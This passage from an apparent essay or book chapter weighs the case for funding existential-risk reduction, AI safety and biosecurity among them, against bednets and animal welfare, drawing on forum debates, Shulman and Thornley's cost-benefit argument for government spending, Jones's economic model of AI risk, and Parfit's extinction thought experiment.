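AI may be different. The forum user Linch, who had proposed a fund for reducing existential risk, expected an AI catastrophe to kill either almost everyone or almost no one. If so, lesser AI disasters add little to the expected death toll, which depends almost entirely on the chance of the worst one.

The strength of the argument also depends on when a catastrophe would happen. A catastrophe in 2090 would kill a much smaller share of the people alive today than one in 2035, because many will have died of other causes by then, and those still alive would have fewer years left to lose. One of Lifland's readers pointed out that his calculations leave this out, because they multiply the risk over a whole century by the whole present population. They therefore overstate the benefit to people now alive.

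### Worth doing and best at the margin

The three premises, if true, show that the work is worth doing, but not that it is the best use of the next dollar. A commenter on the forum version of Nanda's post complained that showing AI and biological risk to be "really important" omits much of what makes them the best thing to work on. Nanda called this a fair criticism. He had already acknowledged in the post that someone could accept the argument and still think climate change, global poverty or factory farming a bigger problem.

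Alexander made the stronger claim that longtermists and "thoughtful" short-termists rarely disagree in practice. To show what a disagreement would look like, he imagined a choice between rescuing 1 billion people from poverty with certainty and preventing a nuclear war that has a 1% chance of killing all 10 billion people. If poverty is a tenth as bad as death, each option is worth 100 million lives, so someone who ignores future generations should be indifferent, while a longtermist would much prefer to prevent the war. But nobody can rescue a billion people from poverty with certainty, and Alexander admitted he had to invent that option to make the two groups disagree.

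A more realistic comparison uses money. Suppose $1 billion lowers the risk of extinction by 0.01 percentage points (pp), say from 5% to 4.99%. With 8 billion people alive, that saves 800,000 lives in expectation, at $1,250 each. A strong health charity might save a life for about $5,000, so the work on extinction saves four times as many lives per dollar. The two are equal if the $1 billion lowers the risk by 0.0025pp, which saves 200,000 lives in expectation. If the reduction is only 0.001pp, each life costs $12,500 and the charity is the better choice.

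The round figure is close to GiveWell's current one. *Our Top Charities* gives an average of $5,500 per life saved for the bednet money GiveWell directed to the Against Malaria Foundation in 2022–2024, which moves the break-even point to about 0.0023 percentage points. But this is an average, and a donor deciding where to give needs to know what an additional dollar would do. In 2025 GiveWell generally considered grants that were at least 8 times as cost-effective as its benchmark, and the money it granted averaged about 16 times, so an extra dollar spent at the threshold would do about half as much good as the average one. If the same ratio applied to bednets, saving one more life would cost about $11,000 and the break-even point would fall to about 0.0011 percentage points.

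Estimates for work on catastrophes need the same correction, and it may be much larger. A commenter who writes for 80,000 Hours, a charity that gives career advice, guessed that the first $1 billion spent on existential risk is very cost-effective. But people will probably spend at least tens of billions over the next few decades. A new donation would fund the last part of that spending, where the commenter thought returns were probably 10 to 100 times lower. On those figures, saving a life in the example would cost between $12,500 and $125,000 instead of $1,250.

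Lifland was less sure about this, at least for AI, because the field was so young that researchers might not yet have found the easiest ways to reduce risk. Another reader assumed logarithmic returns, where each doubling of total spending removes the same amount of risk. On that assumption, each extra dollar removes less risk than the one before, but nobody knows how far returns have already fallen.

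Self-interest alone does not support the argument, which requires concern for billions of strangers alive today, though not for future generations. Alexander writes that unaligned AI might kill "you and everyone you know", but if $1 billion lowers the risk by 0.01 percentage points, it improves any one person's chance of survival by 1 in 10,000. Lifland observes that people who cared only about themselves or their families would probably do better to enjoy their lives than to work on AI safety.

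### How much risk a dollar removes

Alexander considered a similar calculation and thought it unlikely to matter. A one-in-a-million chance of preventing the apocalypse is worth about 7,000 lives, he wrote, and GiveWell's charities could save that many for $30 million. But he expected that $30 million spent on existential risk would do much better than one in a million. Lifland replied that this was not obvious. The same rate works out at $3 billion for a 0.01pp reduction in risk, which is only three times the upper limit Linch had proposed for his fund, a small difference given how rough these estimates are.

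Lifland then compared several kinds of work, counting only the lives of those now alive.

| Work | Cost per life or equivalent | What the figure assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Existential risk in general | $125–$1,250 | Linch's proposed fund meets its target of 0.01pp for $100 million to $1 billion |
| AI | $375 | $3 billion removes a hundredth of a 10% risk |
| Animal welfare | $450 | It does ten times as much good per dollar as GiveWell's charities |
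| Engineered pandemics | $1,000 | The work is about 100 times as effective as a conservative published estimate |
| Nuclear war | $1,250 | $25 billion removes a hundredth of a 40% chance of a war that kills 5 billion people |
| Global health | $4,500 | GiveWell's estimate at the time |

Lifland concluded that the options in the table were roughly level. Every row about catastrophes comes out ahead of global health, which seems to support Alexander, but Lifland regarded differences of 10 or even 100 times as within the error of such estimates. On that view, someone who ignored future people would have no clear reason to put existential risk first.

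The first row also comes from a proposal about how much donors should be willing to pay, as one reader pointed out, so it doesn't estimate what the work achieves. A donor can set a target that no project meets. Linch thought the figures could still be right, but said that much of his intuition came from an afternoon of relatively clear thinking followed by a few days of less careful work, whereas GiveWell's analyses take years.

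The same calculation gives much higher costs with Nanda's minimum probabilities. With a 1% risk from AI instead of 10%, the cost of saving a life rises from $375 to $3,750, which is still slightly cheaper than bednets. With a 0.1% risk of extinction from biology instead of 3%, it rises from $1,000 to about $30,000, far more than bednets. Both figures rely on Lifland's optimistic assumption about how much the work can achieve. To compete with bednets at Nanda's probability, biosecurity would need to get much of its value from reducing the harm of smaller pandemics, which it might do. One of Lifland's readers pointed to vaccine technology, which defends against the worst pathogens and also helped against COVID, where vaccines saved an estimated 20 million lives.

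Nobody can check these estimates against results. Surveys and trials can in principle detect whether GiveWell's charities have stopped saving lives, but if a grant lowers the risk of extinction from 5% to 4.99%, the world will almost certainly look the same as if the grant had done nothing. Alexander himself says that we can't reliably calculate such small numbers. Lifland is suspicious of ignoring them for that reason. A day's work by an average AI safety researcher must have some expected effect, and it is surely smaller than one in a million. Anyone who funds that researcher is relying, at least implicitly, on a guess about such effects.

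This is true, but it doesn't make the guesses any better, and it gives a reason to lower them. A donor who compares many uncertain options and picks the one with the highest estimate will tend to pick one whose estimate is too high, a problem known as the optimizer's curse. The problem gets worse as the evidence behind the estimates gets thinner.

In the comments on *Talking about longtermism isn't very important*, people still disagreed about whether the case for reducing existential risk depends on concern for future people. Thornley, Shulman's co-author, said that by their more optimistic calculations, saving a present person's life would cost about $9,000, and that malaria prevention would save about two people for the same money. He concluded that concern for future people is a crux for reducing existential risk, meaning that changing one's mind about it would change one's priorities.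 Another commenter called this clearly wrong, arguing that if a project on the scale of the Manhattan Project, at $26 billion in today's money, lowered existential risk by one percentage point, it would save living people for $325 each.

The two commenters' figures differ by a factor of nearly 30, and the gap does not depend on any claim about ethics. The $9,000 figure did not persuade the post's author because the risk reduction behind it seemed "pretty vibes-based", an objection that also applies to the $325 figure. Thornley agreed that any such calculation has to be vibes-based, since there is so little evidence about how much a project would reduce the risk.

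People close to Open Philanthropy took part in this debate before the portfolio changed its name. Lifland collected their responses from Twitter, with a warning not to take every tweet too seriously. Luke Muehlhauser, who worked on AI grants there, thought it was hard to make progress on these risks, especially on AI. He therefore thought that valuing future people might be necessary for the work to beat bednets, though perhaps not for it to pass a government's cost-benefit test. Lifland reports that Berger shared his scepticism about how much the work could achieve. Moskovitz, the organisation's main funder, by contrast did not find it a decisive objection that the work was "merely 4-20X better" without counting future people. He added that biosecurity would do a lot of good along the way even if there were no threat of extinction.

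So in 2022 Berger, already one of Open Philanthropy's two chief executives, doubted one of the premises that the urgent case needs most. His later footnote on the new name is consistent with that doubt. In it he supports the claim that the work is worth doing, but does not say that it would be a better use of money than malaria nets if future people did not count.

### Animals

Barnes guessed that reducing global catastrophic risks is probably not the best way to help those alive today, and he was thinking mainly of helping farm animals instead. Lifland's figure of $450 puts animal welfare level with AI, but it depends heavily on how much a chicken's suffering counts compared with a human's. His source weighted animals by their number of neurons, which one reader considered about the most pessimistic plausible method. Chickens respond to suffering much as humans do, and the reader thought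 a fairer weighting could make work on factory farming 10 to 1,000 times as cost-effective as work on existential risk. Another commenter estimated that campaigns for chickens are 10,000 times as cost-effective as GiveWell's fund, but only by counting a chicken for twice as much as a human, a weight he conceded most people find too high.

Animals also complicate the case for preventing human extinction, since extinction would end factory farming. If the suffering on farms outweighs the good in human lives, someone who looks only at the near future might not want to prevent extinction at all. Few people would act on this conclusion. In a comment on Lifland's post, Alexander treats it as one of a dozen annoying questions that such calculations raise. He doubts that ordinary people would hesitate between preventing the death of everyone they love and giving chickens bigger cages. He is probably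 right, but Lifland asked which of the two does more good.

A strict present-people view avoids the problem by leaving animals out. Even if it included animals alive now, most campaigns would do little for them. Farmed chickens live between 40 days and two years, and farmers who give up cages usually do so with the next flock. The case for animal welfare therefore also depends on beings that do not yet exist, though only those that will exist within a few years. The donors most likely to prefer animal welfare to AI safety are people who care about the near future in general, a much more common position than caring only about those already born.

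### Two replies to Barnes

Ian David Moss of the Effective Institutions Project, a group that advises donors, replied that his group had made rough calculations and found work on global catastrophic risks "tough to beat" even when it counted only effects within ten years. He argued that people assume global health is the best way to help in the near term because a respected evaluator chose it from among causes with highly developed evidence. Without requiring such evidence, he said, many other options look competitive with bednets. He added that this applies to donors who are comfortable acting on expected value with wide uncertainty, and that his group had not yet included animal welfare.

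His reply helps with a puzzle that Barnes raised. Open Philanthropy divides its money among worldviews, which are sets of moral and empirical assumptions it uses to compare grants. This approach can justify funding both AI and malaria work if AI work is best when future people count fully and malaria work is best when they don't. But that defence fails if AI work also does more than malaria work for people alive today, and Barnes asked why anyone would then keep giving to global health. If the urgent argument succeeds completely, it therefore threatens Open Philanthropy's global health portfolio more than it threatens longtermism.

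Moss would answer that the two portfolios also differ in how much evidence they require, as Karnofsky said when he divided the organisation in 2021. A donor who wants proof will choose bednets, while one who is equally concerned for living people but willing to bet on a rough estimate may choose AI. This is a coherent reason to fund both, but it does not depend on how far in the future the benefits are.

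Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, thought Barnes had left out most of what living people stand to gain. He argued that if advanced AI goes well, it might make their lives more than 1,000 times better, through immortality, greater intelligence and experiences nobody can have today. Preventing a catastrophe would then save much more than the forty or so years an average person might otherwise have left, and reducing existential risk would easily do more good than providing bednets. Work on animal welfare would also look less valuable by comparison.

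Greenblatt's case replaces a claim about distant generations with a claim about technology that is at least as hard to verify. A donor who rejects longtermism because it depends on speculation about the future has little reason to accept this claim instead. Greenblatt also notes that if only experiences somewhat like our present ones count, speeding up AI might do more good than making it safer, a conclusion that people who worry about AI would dislike. In his reply to Alexander, MacAskill had raised a related worry that people may decide to accelerate AI if they hear how much it could do for their own generation and think the danger is small by comparison.

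### Between living people and the far future

Most people who reject longtermism do not hold the strict present-people view either. *Common-sense cases where “hypothetical future people” matter* gives examples of government projects that would help children who start school in 2028 or the residents of a floodplain in 2042. Many of these people will not have been born when the government decides, and ignoring them would make many familiar policies look like a waste of money. *Talking about longtermism isn’t very important* similarly argues, in reply to Thornley, that the realistic alternative to longtermism is to give future people some weight but less than those alive today, and that reducing existential risk tends to look good as long as the discount is small.

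How small it must be depends on how much extra value the argument needs. The commenter from 80,000 Hours thought that putting existential risk first probably requires valuing future generations at 10 to 100 times the present one. Howie Lempel, who later became interim head of Open Philanthropy's catastrophic-risk work, said he probably wouldn't be working on existential risk if he knew the future would contain only about ten times as many beings as are alive today. He stressed that this was what he would do, not what he ought to do, since poverty and animal suffering moved him more.

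A simple model, in which the population stays constant and everyone alive has 40 years left, gives the discount rates that would reach that range. At 1.5% a year, the rate that MacAskill described as typical among economists, counting all future people roughly doubles the value of preventing extinction. That could decide a close comparison with bednets, but it would not make up for a tenfold fall in returns. To multiply the value by ten, the rate has to be about 0.25% a year, at which a life a century from now still counts for nearly 80% as much as one today.

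## The cost-benefit case for government spending on catastrophe prevention

Muehlhauser thought that work on existential risk might pass a government's cost-benefit test without counting future people. Shulman and Thornley argue that it passes easily. The test is much easier than the one a charity faces, because American agencies will spend millions of dollars to save one American life, while a donor can save a life abroad for a few thousand.

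Shulman and Thornley posted the argument on the Effective Altruism Forum on 18 March 2023, when Open Philanthropy still had a "Longtermism" portfolio. A later working paper of theirs lists Shulman as an adviser to Open Philanthropy, so people there probably knew the argument before they changed the label.

### Why the longtermist argument overshoots

The best-known longtermist case for preventing catastrophes is that the future population could be enormous, their lives would probably be good, and it is better if more good lives exist. It would therefore be an overwhelming loss if future generations never lived. Shulman and Thornley see two problems with offering this argument to a democratic government. First, many people deny that the loss would be overwhelming. Second, if it would be, then even a minuscule reduction in risk justifies almost any burden on people alive now, so the argument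 "overshoots" the modest conclusion that governments should do more.

Shulman and Thornley give examples of what a government that accepted the argument might do. It could pay researchers large salaries to leave any field that adds even slightly to existential risk. It could build self-sustaining colonies, perhaps deep underground, whose residents would never leave and would train to rebuild civilisation. To pay for this, it would raise taxes and cut spending that does little to reduce existential risk, such as Social Security, many kinds of medical care, parks and the arts. They call such a policy "democratically unacceptable", meaning that a democratic government could not adopt and maintain it.

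They also warn advocates against calculating the cost per life saved with all future people included, then telling a government that the result falls below its usual threshold. They cite a 2007 paper by Jason Matheny for this shortcut. A government that funded everything that passed this test would soon spend more than most of its citizens would accept.

Toby Ord, whose estimates supply the chapter's main risk figures, disagreed in the comments on Shulman and Thornley's forum version. He wrote that someone can believe people matter equally whenever they live and still think there are limits to the sacrifices a government may force on its citizens. There are also reasons to dread extinction that don't depend on the size of the future, such as a feeling that we should not be the ones to break a chain of 10,000 generations. His proposal in *The Precipice* was hardly extreme. He wanted the world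 to spend at least 100 times as much on existential risk as it did, which would be more than it spends on ice cream, and perhaps 1% of world output in the longer term.

Thornley accepted that such arguments do not overshoot, but replied that they don't establish where a government should stop spending. They don't specify how much risk a project must remove per $1 billion to be worth funding. This is a good reply, because Ord's 1% sounds reasonable but nothing in the chain-of-generations argument favours it over 0.1% or 5%.

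Ord also suspected a straw man. He knew of nobody who wanted to impose strong longtermism on voters regardless of feasibility, and he did not hold that view himself. Thornley said that he and Shulman had no particular opponent in mind. They were writing partly for policymakers who had met only the simplest longtermist argument and might assume that longtermists held that view.

They also disagreed about the word "unacceptable". Ord preferred "infeasible", because voters elect representatives partly to lead, and people admire politicians who acted on moral grounds ahead of public opinion, such as those who helped end slavery. Thornley kept "unacceptable", but only for policies that cost many times more than citizens would willingly pay and exceed that amount by a large sum. He agreed that the word does not fit a $10 million programme that saves a tenth of a life, which is wasteful but too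 small to burden anyone.

### The calculation

Shulman and Thornley give future generations no weight in their own argument. They use the value of a statistical life (VSL), which American agencies derive mainly from the extra pay people demand for dangerous jobs. If 10,000 workers each accept a 1-in-10,000 chance of death for an extra $1,000, they receive a total of $10 million for one expected death, so the VSL is $10 million.

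The calculation has six steps:

1. Ord's estimates for the next hundred years are 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for full-scale nuclear war. If these are independent, the chance of avoiding all three is 0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95 ≈ 0.83, so the chance of at least one is about 17%. At a constant rate, that is 1.85% per decade.
2. A package of measures costing less than $400 billion lowers the risk over the next decade by at least 0.1 percentage points.
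3. A global catastrophe, as they define it, kills at least 5 billion people out of fewer than 9 billion. If Americans face the average risk, each American's chance of dying falls by 0.1pp × 5/9, or about 0.055pp. Over 330 million people, this saves at least 181,500 lives in expectation.
4. The Department of Transportation's VSL for 2021 ranges from about $7 million to $16.5 million. At $7 million, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
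5. The government pays the whole cost now and gets the benefit only after ten years. Discounted at 7% a year, the benefit is $1.27 trillion ÷ 1.07¹⁰ ≈ $646 billion.
6. About 80% of the years of life saved would go to Americans who are already alive. Their share is worth about $517 billion, which is still more than the package costs.

Shulman and Thornley consider most of these inputs too cautious. They think 0.5 percentage points is a better estimate of the reduction in risk, and they prefer the department's main value of a statistical life, $11.8 million, and a discount rate of 3%. The benefit then rises to about $8 trillion, more than 20 times the cost.

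The itemised costs come to $319.6 billion, which they round up to $400 billion:

| Part of the package | Cost over ten years |
|---|---|
| The Biden administration's request for pandemic preparedness, extended from five years to ten | $176.4 billion |
| A Nucleic Acid Observatory, to look for new pathogens in waterways and wastewater across the United States | $122.4 billion |
| A larger budget for the Biological Weapons Convention | $0.8 billion |
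| Measures against nuclear war, such as taking missiles off hair-trigger alert | Up to $10 billion |
| Research on AI safety and governance | Up to $10 billion |

### How much depends on the 0.1 percentage points

The dollar calculation does not use the 17% or the 1.85%. Those figures only make a 0.1pp reduction look modest, since it is about one-eighteenth of the decade's risk. The result depends directly on the 0.1pp, which is a judgement rather than a measurement.

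To defend their estimate, Shulman and Thornley ask readers to imagine an enormous set of worlds that resemble ours but differ in everything we are uncertain about. They claim that the package would prevent a global catastrophe this decade in at least one in 1,000 of those worlds, and call this a low bar. The thought experiment clarifies what the estimate means but gives no evidence that it is right.

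The package breaks even if it reduces risk by about 0.06pp (0.1pp × $400 billion ÷ $646 billion), or about 0.08pp if only Americans alive today count. The conservative estimate of 0.1pp leaves little room for error. The table shows how the result changes with the inputs. Shulman and Thornley give the benefits of $517 billion, $646 billion and $8.05 trillion, and the other benefits in the table come from the same method.

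| Reduction in risk | VSL | Discount rate | Benefit | Benefit per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1pp, Americans alive today only | $7 million | 7% | $517 billion | $1.30 |
| 0.1pp | $7 million | 7% | $646 billion | $1.60 |
| 0.1pp | $11.8 million | 3% | $1.59 trillion | $4 |
| 0.5pp | $7 million | 7% | $3.2 trillion | $8 |
| 0.5pp | $11.8 million | 3% | $8.05 trillion | $20 |
| 0.01pp | $11.8 million | 3% | $159 billion | $0.40 |

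The assumed reduction in risk accounts for a factor of five in the twelvefold rise from $1.60 to $20, while the VSL and the discount rate together account for only about 2.5. Experts can use data to argue about the VSL and the discount rate, but nobody has comparable data on how much risk the package would remove. If it removes only 0.01pp, it fails the cost-benefit test even with the preferred VSL and discount rate.

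Ord thought that officials would disapprove of a calculation that relied so heavily on a speculative number. Thornley agreed that this was a major problem, but noted that a speculative estimate can be unbiased, and so as likely to be too low as too high. This doesn't show that this particular estimate is unbiased.

### Whether each part passes

Ord also objected that cost-benefit analysis should evaluate each additional dollar of spending, since a government can fund some parts of the package and drop others. If the whole package only just passes, its less effective parts probably fail, so a government that followed the test would fund a smaller package. Thornley called this an important point and replied that, with less conservative inputs, each measure would plausibly pass by itself. He then wrote the paragraph using those inputs.

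A rough check using the itemised costs shows that the AI spending needs a far smaller reduction in risk to pay for itself than the pandemic spending does. Nearly 94% of the money goes to pandemics and about 3% to AI, although AI accounts for more than half of the risk. On the conservative inputs, the $10 billion for AI pays for itself if it lowers the decade's risk by about 0.0015 percentage points, or about 0.14% of Ord's figure for AI. The $300 billion for pandemics must lower the risk by about 0.046 percentage points, or 15% of Ord's figure for engineered pandemics.

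The same breakdown makes a 0.5pp reduction hard to believe. On Ord's figures, engineered pandemics contribute only about 0.3pp to the decade's risk. Even if the biosecurity spending removed all of that, the other 0.2pp would have to come from $20 billion spent on reducing risks from AI and nuclear weapons. However, Shulman and Thornley think the pandemic figure should be higher, because Ord's 3% leaves out pandemics that kill billions without destroying humanity's potential.

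Shulman and Thornley give a second, much firmer justification for the pandemic spending in a footnote. One estimate puts the cost of COVID-19 to the United States at $16 trillion. Pandemics that bad have struck about once a century, so the annual risk is about 1%, and lowering it to 0.8% would be worth $32 billion a year. The pandemic measures cost about $30 billion a year. This argument doesn't depend on forecasting an unprecedented event, but it does depend on the measures preventing about one such pandemic in five, and it doesn't justify spending on AI.

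The case is weaker outside the United States. Ord noted that the United Kingdom has a fifth of the population and, by his estimate, uses a value of a statistical life about a fifth as high, so the same package would benefit its own citizens about 1/25 as much. Even at Shulman and Thornley's preferred benefit-cost ratio of 20, Britain would get back only 80 pence for each pound. Shulman and Thornley answered that countries could share the cost. Ord replied that such agreements are notoriously hard to reach, even when every party would gain. Thornley's counterexample was the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, which by Cass Sunstein's account was worthwhile for the United States even acting alone, and more so when others joined.

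If the package costs $400 billion and lowers the risk by 0.1 percentage point, it would save an expected 5 million lives worldwide at $80,000 each. A philanthropist can save a life for far less by funding bednets.

### Using the VSL for the death of billions

The VSL comes from studies of small risks to individuals, and it stops making sense for large ones. At $7 million each, 330 million Americans would be worth about $2,300 trillion, far more than they could pay to save themselves. Shulman and Thornley's package avoids this problem because it lowers each person's risk by only 0.055 percentage points over ten years, or about 0.0055 points a year, which is roughly half the reduction often used in VSL studies.

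The VSL may not fully capture what people would lose. A pilot who takes extra pay to test new planes expects his family to live on if he crashes. Most victims of a global catastrophe would lose their own lives and nearly everyone they love, and survivors would suffer too. Shulman and Thornley think people would pay more to avoid such a death. They note that American and British officials have recommended a higher VSL for cancer than for accidents, because cancer is usually a worse way to die.

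Other official methods give lower figures. Health economists often value a quality-adjusted life year (one year in full health) instead of a whole life. Shulman and Thornley calculate that at $100,000 per year, lowering the risk by 0.1 percentage points is worth about $412 billion, which barely covers the cost. At the $50,000 that American researchers often cite, it would be worth only $206 billion. They consider $50,000 outdated, since nobody has adjusted it for inflation or growth since the mid-1990s, and believe that many of the measures would pass a cost-benefit test even at that value.

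The policy also faces a political difficulty, because voters may not accept the probabilities behind it. Shulman and Thornley call it democratically acceptable partly because it reflects what citizens will pay for safety, but that willingness to pay determines only how much reducing a given risk is worth. The probabilities come from Ord and a few other specialists, and Shulman and Thornley themselves describe the public as widely ignorant of these risks. A voter who thinks that AI has no chance of killing billions would see the AI spending as a waste, however much she values her life.

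### The discount rate since 2023

The 3% and 7% rates come from Circular A-4, the White House's guidance to agencies on how to analyse regulations. A revision in November 2023 dropped the 7% rate. According to the National Law Review, it set default rates that start at 2.0% and fall gradually to 1.1% for effects in 2164–2172. At 2%, Shulman and Thornley's conservative benefit would be $1.04 trillion instead of $646 billion, and the package would break even if it reduced risk by about 0.04 percentage points. The Sabin Center for Climate Change Law's *Office of Management and Budget (OMB) Revisions to Circular A-4* notes that the revision also explained when agencies may consider effects abroad. This would help the case for a package whose benefits go mostly to foreigners.

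The new rules lasted little more than a year. The White House withdrew them in February 2025 and reinstated the 2003 version, according to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*. EDGI's *Changes to EPA's COBRA Tool Have Major Implications for Climate Policy* attributes the change to President Trump's Executive Order 14192. The 7% rate that Shulman and Thornley chose as a harsh assumption is therefore official guidance again. Moreover, the circular covers regulations, but most of their package is spending that Congress would have to approve, and Congress has no duty to apply the test.

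### Pure longtermist goods

Shulman and Thornley use the term "pure longtermist goods" for projects that would do a lot for humanity's long-term prospects but little for people alive today. Their main example is a refuge, a large, well-stocked shelter whose occupants could survive a catastrophe and rebuild civilisation afterwards. A refuge for a few thousand people would save almost none of the present population, so it has almost no value under a test that counts American lives saved. Longtermists would value it far more, because those few thousand people might allow humanity to recover from a catastrophe that would otherwise end human history.

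Shulman and Thornley think a government can still pay for refuges if its citizens want them. Eric Posner and Cass Sunstein have argued that cost-benefit analysis should include what people would pay to uphold their moral commitments, which Shulman and Thornley call altruistic willingness to pay. There is precedent for this in a Department of Justice assessment of a rule on access to buildings, which considered how much people who don't use wheelchairs would pay to make buildings accessible to those who do. If Americans would give an average of $5 a year for the sake of the distant future, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on refuges.

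Longtermism has a limited role in this scheme, hence the chapter's subtitle. Longtermists may try to persuade their fellow citizens to care more about the distant future, and governments should then spend what those citizens are willing to pay. Shulman and Thornley also want longtermists to commit, in private as well as in public, not to press governments for more. Otherwise, they think, people will reasonably fear what longtermists would do with power and shut them out.

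Shulman and Thornley say this would cost longtermists little, because a policy guided by cost-benefit analysis would reduce existential risk by "almost as much" as a strong longtermist one. They give two reasons:

- The best ways to reduce existential risk, such as AI safety research and early detection of pathogens, also save present lives cheaply enough to pass the test. The measures that fail it are much less effective.
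- Each measure leaves less for the next one to do. Suppose that an engineered pathogen has a 10% chance of spreading, and a 10% chance of causing an existential catastrophe if it spreads, for a total risk of 1%. Safer laboratories would halve the first number and better detection would halve the second. Either one removes 0.5pp by itself, but whichever comes second removes only 0.25pp.

"How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?" accepts that a policy based on cost-benefit analysis and a strong longtermist policy would treat nuclear war differently. Ord's figures make a full-scale nuclear war about fifty times as likely as an existential catastrophe from nuclear war, so preventing such wars does far more to save present lives than to reduce existential risk. A strong longtermist would probably move some of the money for preventing nuclear war to AI and pandemics.

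Shulman and Thornley don't put a number on "almost as much." They illustrate the overlap with a graph, but say it isn't to scale and the projects' exact positions on it are provisional. Ord thought the test would justify a much smaller package than theirs, especially outside the United States, which would widen the gap. Even a gap that is small in percentage points may be large to a strong longtermist. On Greaves and MacAskill's restricted estimate, reducing the risk by another 0.01 percentage points would be worth ten billion lives. Such a longtermist would accept Shulman and Thornley's compromise because voters won't allow more, rather than because the difference is small.

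### Economic models of AI risk

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the Stanford economist Jones (2025) asks a similar question about AI alone. He starts from a value of a statistical life of $10 million, which implies that an American would pay $100,000 to avoid a 1% chance of death, more than a year's GDP per person (about $85,000). He adds that Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP during the COVID-19 pandemic in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%, though he does not claim that this was the right amount.

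What people would pay to be safe is only half of the question, because the money may not make them safe. Jones's model combines the two in one equation:

s / (1 − s) = η × δ × V

Here, s is the share of income that society spends on reducing the risk, δ is the risk, and V is the value of a person's remaining life, measured in years of consumption. η is the effectiveness of the spending, the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. With what Jones considers low values (η = 0.01, δ = 1% and V = 180), the right-hand side is 1.8%, so society should spend about 1.8% of GDP.

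In Jones's fuller baseline, AI has a 1% chance of killing everyone in ten years' time. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending one year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. Jones finds that society should spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. He also ran 10 million simulations with varied inputs. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1% of GDP, and in 65.1% of the runs it was at least 1%, or more than $310 billion a year for the United States (Gilson 2026). In 33.1% of the runs it was zero, because the risk was tiny or the spending hardly worked. These figures ignore future generations. Counting one future generation as large as the present one raises the baseline spending from 15.8% to 29.5% of GDP.

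These shares are hard to reconcile with Jones's inputs. He values removing all the removable risk at about 60% of one year's GDP, but spending 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years would total 158% of a year's GDP and remove only two-thirds of that risk. The model probably counts spending in ten-year periods and the value of life in single years, which would make the benefit look ten times too large.

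With consistent units, the baseline seems to justify no spending. Spending a full year's GDP, $85,000 per person, would lower the risk by 0.25pp, which is worth $25,000 per person at $10 million a life. Even the first dollars spent, which are the most effective, would each bring less than a dollar of benefit. If the risk is 5%, the lower of the median answers in a survey of AI researchers that Jones cites, the same spending would be worth $125,000 per person, more than it costs. Jones may well be right that society spends too little, but the 8% average and the 1% floor are not safe to rely on until someone reworks the simulations.

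Jones's guess about how much spending can reduce risk is also very different from Shulman and Thornley's. In Jones's baseline, $400 billion would lower the risk from AI by less than 0.005 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley expect the same sum, spent mostly on pandemics, to lower the total risk by at least 20 times as much.

*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), by Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner, avoids the problem by leaving effectiveness out. They compare a world in which advanced AI might destroy humanity with one in which it is certain to go well, and ask what share of consumption a benevolent planner would give up each year to get the safe world. Even with a risk of around 1%, which they associate with the AI researcher Yann LeCun, a well-known sceptic about such dangers, the planner would give up at least 10%. They conclude that underinvestment in AI safety is "colossal". But their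 model assumes that the payments buy complete safety, which no real programme offers. The payments also continue for ever, so the model counts future people too, whereas Jones's baseline counts only people alive today.

The same methods can also favour taking the risk. In a 2024 paper, Jones asked how much danger people should accept in exchange for the growth AI might bring. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) summarises his finding that explosive growth outweighs the existential risk only if people keep gaining a good deal from extra consumption as they get richer, or if they expect AI to lengthen their lives considerably. The second condition gives some support to MacAskill's worry that people who think mainly of their own generation may want to accelerate AI.

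## Where the two framings recommend different work

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit compared three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Peace is best and extinction is worst, but Parfit asked whether the difference is greater between peace and the first war or between the two wars. In a world of 8 billion people, the first war kills 7.92 billion and the second kills 80 million more, so if only deaths count, the first difference is 99 times as large. Parfit expected most people to think the first difference is greater. He thought the second was "very much greater" because the Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years and civilisation is only a few thousand years old, so survivors of the first war could still have almost all of human history ahead of them.

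Classical utilitarians will agree with Parfit because extinction would remove so much possible happiness. But he also mentioned people who see little value in the mere sum of happiness and care instead about science, the arts and progress towards a just world. They should agree too, since the greatest achievements in these areas would come in later centuries. So a person can agree with Parfit without believing that adding happy people always makes the world better.

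Schubert, Caviola and Faber put a version of the question to the public in *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (2019), changing 99% to 80% so that recovery would seem more plausible. Among people who ranked the outcomes in the expected order, only 23% of a British sample and 19% of an American one thought the second gap was larger, compared with 86% of a small group who had made existential risk their main cause. When other participants were told that any survivors would go on to a very long and wonderful future, 77% of the British and 67% of the Americans agreed with Parfit. Most people's unprompted answer fits the GCR framing, but it depends heavily on what they assume about the future.

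### Two grants

Funders choose between projects that each take a little off some risk. Suppose one has enough money for only one of these:

- Grant A lowers the chance of a catastrophe that kills 4 billion of the world's 8 billion people by 0.01pp.
- Grant B lowers the chance of human extinction by 0.001pp.

On a present-people view, A saves 400,000 lives in expectation (4 billion × 0.0001) and B saves 80,000 (8 billion × 0.00001), so A is five times as good.

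Now suppose that a trillion people will live in the future if humanity survives, and that humanity is certain to recover from A's catastrophe and then have the same future as before. Grant A is still worth 400,000 lives, because the later generations would live with or without it. Grant B is worth about 10 million, 25 times as many. A trillion is far below Greaves and MacAskill's estimates, and B would be worth more than A with any future population above 32 billion, four times the number of people alive now.

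The assumption that recovery is certain matters much more. If the survivors might never recover, grant A also protects the future, and each percentage point of the chance that they never recover adds a million lives to its value. A overtakes B again when that chance reaches roughly 10%. A larger future raises the value of both grants, so it wouldn't help B. With a very large future, the break-even point is the ratio between the two reductions in risk, 0.001 to 0.01.

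| Assumptions | Grant A | Grant B | Better grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only present people count | 400,000 lives | 80,000 lives | A, by 5 to 1 |
| A trillion future people, certain recovery | 400,000 | 10.1 million | B, by 25 to 1 |
| A trillion future people, 5% chance of no recovery | 5.4 million | 10.1 million | B, by almost 2 to 1 |
| A trillion future people, 20% chance of no recovery | 20.4 million | 10.1 million | A, by 2 to 1 |

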